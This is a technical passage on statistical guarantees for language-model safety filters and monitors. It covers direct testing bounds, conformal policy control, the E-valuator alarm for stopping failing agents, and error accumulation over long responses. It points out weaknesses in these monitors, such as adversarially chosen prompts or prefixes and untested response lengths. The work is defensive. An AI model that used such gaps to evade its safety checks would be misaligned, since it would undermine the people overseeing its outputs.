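The simplest way to bound missed harm is to test the finished system. The developer fixes the estimator, the ceiling, the number of candidates and the fallback, then runs the system on fresh prompts and has the judge label the complete responses. This test covers any text generated after a rejection and needs no theory about the estimator's errors.

If the true rate of harm is r, the probability that n independent responses are all safe is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability that 3,000 responses are all safe is just under 5 per cent, so 3,000 safe responses support an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the rate of harm with 95 per cent confidence. Each harmful response raises the number of responses needed to support the same limit at the same confidence.

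| Harmful responses found | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The developer has to fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high. Planning for more than 3,000 is also wise, because a system with a true rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a harmful response.

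Testing several ceilings creates a similar problem, since the best result may be due to luck. If the developer tests ten ceilings and wants 95 per cent confidence in whichever one passes, a simple correction requires 99.5 per cent confidence for each, or about 5,300 clean trials per ceiling. The developer can use fewer trials by fixing the order of the ceilings beforehand, testing them one at a time, and stopping at the first failure. The usual 3,000 clean trials per ceiling are then enough, because the developer can accept an unacceptable ceiling only if the first such ceiling in the order passes by luck.

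These numbers assume a reliable judge. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful responses at random, the limit of 0.1 per cent becomes 0.125 per cent. If it also flags 1 per cent of safe responses, a perfect system would seem to fail about 30 times in 3,000, and people would have to check those cases. The measured failure rate also depends on how strict the judge is. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, a second model independently labelled the same video. At that model's usual cut-off, the safety system left about 2 per cent of the harmful frames, but at a stricter cut-off it left 16 per cent.

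The trials should use different prompts, because a thousand answers to one prompt provide little information about other prompts. Even then, the limit applies only to the average rate of harm across prompts. That rate could be below 0.1 per cent even if one prompt in 2,000 produced harm every time, and an attacker needs to find only one such prompt. Resistance to attacks therefore has to be tested separately.

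### Starting from a system that is already safe

Direct testing requires the developer to run a system whose safety is unknown. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the past output of a safer system instead. Let π₀ be a system with an acceptable rate of harm and π₁ a more useful one that nobody has tested. Their method combines the two, giving each response y a probability proportional to

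min(π₁(y), β · π₀(y))

Raising the cap β lets the combined system move further from π₀ and behave more like π₁. The program can sample from the combined system by drawing responses from one of the two original systems and rejecting some of them.

The stored responses from π₀ then serve as calibration data. If the combined system is three times as likely as π₀ to write a response, that response counts three times in the average harm. As a precaution, the method adds one imaginary response with the worst possible harm and the largest possible weight. It raises the cap step by step and stops before the first value at which this adjusted average exceeds the target. Every smaller cap on the list has met the target, so the method works even if harm doesn't rise steadily with the cap.

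For binary harm and a target α below one half, the theorem limits the expected harm to

α + (1 − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example replaces another. With a target of 0.05 and an ε of 0.02, the limit is 0.069. The response's verdict doesn't have to change smoothly with the cap. Only the system's own probabilities do, and the formula for the mixture ensures that.

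A strictly filtered model, or one that often refuses, could serve as π₀ for text. The developer would first have to show that its rate of harm is acceptable, probably by direct testing. The method also needs the probability of each complete response under both systems. A filter that stops at the first acceptable candidate doesn't compute these probabilities, because it never finds the total probability of the allowed tokens.

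Long responses are another obstacle. If two systems' log-probabilities differ by only 0.05 nats per token, always in the same direction, the ratio of their probabilities for a 300-token response is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. The stored responses then provide little evidence about the new system, and the method may have to stay close to the safe one. Also, Prinster and colleagues' theorem covers only the exact weights, but in practice they use approximations because the exact weights take too much computation.

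Their experiments tested tasks other than preventing harmful chat responses. In one, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals eventually violated the constraints. With control, the violation rate followed the chosen target, and moderate targets improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a related method removed doubtful claims from medical answers and kept the share of false claims at or below the target. That share can rise as the filter becomes stricter, since the filter may also remove true claims.

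The guarantee is again an average over prompts and calibration sets. Prinster and colleagues say that it is less informative about whether a particular action is safe for a particular prompt, and that a new calibration may be needed if the prompts change.

### Turning a series of scores into an alarm

The filter uses one estimate at a time, although the whole series may contain more information. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the series to decide when to stop an AI agent that is likely to fail its task. A separate model scores the agent's work after each step. A simple logistic regression at each step, fitted to past runs, then estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. This is the same kind of likelihood ratio as in the proof about false interventions.

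If the ratio were exact, the threshold could be set at 1/α without further data, because by Ville's inequality at most a share α of successful runs would ever reach it. Because the ratio is learned, the researchers instead record the highest value it reaches in each of a second set of successful runs, and place the threshold near the top of these values. They choose the exact threshold with a binomial calculation, so that the limit on false alarms holds with a stated confidence for the developer's own calibration set, not just on average over many sets. For 860 safe responses, a 5 per cent target and 95 per cent confidence, this would allow only 32 false alarms in the calibration set, instead of the 42 allowed by a guarantee that holds on average.

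The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, with a target false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. A rate this high would be unacceptable in most products, but it makes the differences easy to see.

| Method | False alarms | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the latest score is below 0.40 | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
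| Latest score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Calibrating the threshold kept false alarms below the target, and using the whole series of scores caught more than twice as many failures as using only the latest score.

Sadhuka and colleagues also show why good calibration of the scores isn't enough. A verifier could correctly give 99 per cent of runs a 0.005 probability of success and the remaining 1 per cent a probability of 0.5. Stopping every run with a score below 0.01 would then lose about half of the successes, not the 1 per cent that the threshold might suggest, because the low-scoring group is so large that it contains about as many successes as the other group.

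The researchers tested only mathematics and question answering, and suggest detecting harmful runs as a future use. They also point out that a developer can swap the two groups and limit missed detections instead. The developer then sets the threshold using harmful responses. To be 95 per cent confident that the alarm misses no more than 0.1 per cent of harmful responses, the developer needs at least 2,995 harmful examples. If 14 per cent of 1,000 HH-RLHF responses are harmful, they provide only 140 examples, and the lowest limit possible at the same confidence is about 2.1 per cent.

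Such a limit is most useful in a system that refuses after an alarm. Users then see only responses that the base model wrote without setting off the alarm, and the calibration data cover those responses. If the base model writes harmful responses 14 per cent of the time and the alarm misses at most 2.1 per cent of them, at most about 0.3 per cent of all responses are harmful and reach users in full. If the system instead samples new text after an alarm, the limit no longer covers its output, because the calibration data don't include that text. A limit on how often the alarm misses a harmful response also doesn't ensure that the alarm sounds in time.

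### Errors across all prefixes and over long responses

Several of the robustness results for steering assume that no estimate is wrong by more than some amount η at any token. No test can confirm this, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen prefixes has a large error, the developer can conclude that fewer than about one in 1,000 prefixes from the same source have one. A system that favours low harm estimates, or an attacker who tries many prompts, can still find those prefixes.

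The simplest guarantee for random backtracking has the same weakness. Rohatgi and colleagues do not establish when ordinary training of the estimator satisfies the conditions they need, or whether other kinds of training would suit these methods better.

Small errors also add up over a long response. Suppose that at each step there is an independent 0.1 per cent chance that the system accepts a token that makes harm certain. Over 500 steps, the probability of at least one such miss is

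1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

At 99.9 per cent accuracy per token, a 500-token response has a 39 per cent chance of being harmful. The chance is about 10 per cent for 100 tokens and about 86 per cent for 2,000. Keeping it below 1 per cent over 500 tokens requires a miss rate of about one in 50,000 per token.

Like false alarms, misses are correlated in practice, so fewer responses would contain one than if they were independent. However they are correlated, the probability that a response contains a miss can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each token, which is 50 per cent in this example. The system can also recover from many misses, because underestimating one token's risk does no harm if the system recognises the danger at the next token and a safe continuation is still likely.

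Judging larger blocks reduces the number of decisions. Ten blocks with a 0.1 per cent miss rate each would give a total miss rate of about 1 per cent, but only if the estimator is as reliable on a block as on a token. The conformal procedure and direct testing don't need this calculation, because both count a complete response as one case. But their results apply only to responses of similar length to those tested. If a developer tests answers of 300 tokens and then lets users request 2,000, the system has many more chances to make a mistake, so the developer has to calibrate and test it again at the new length.
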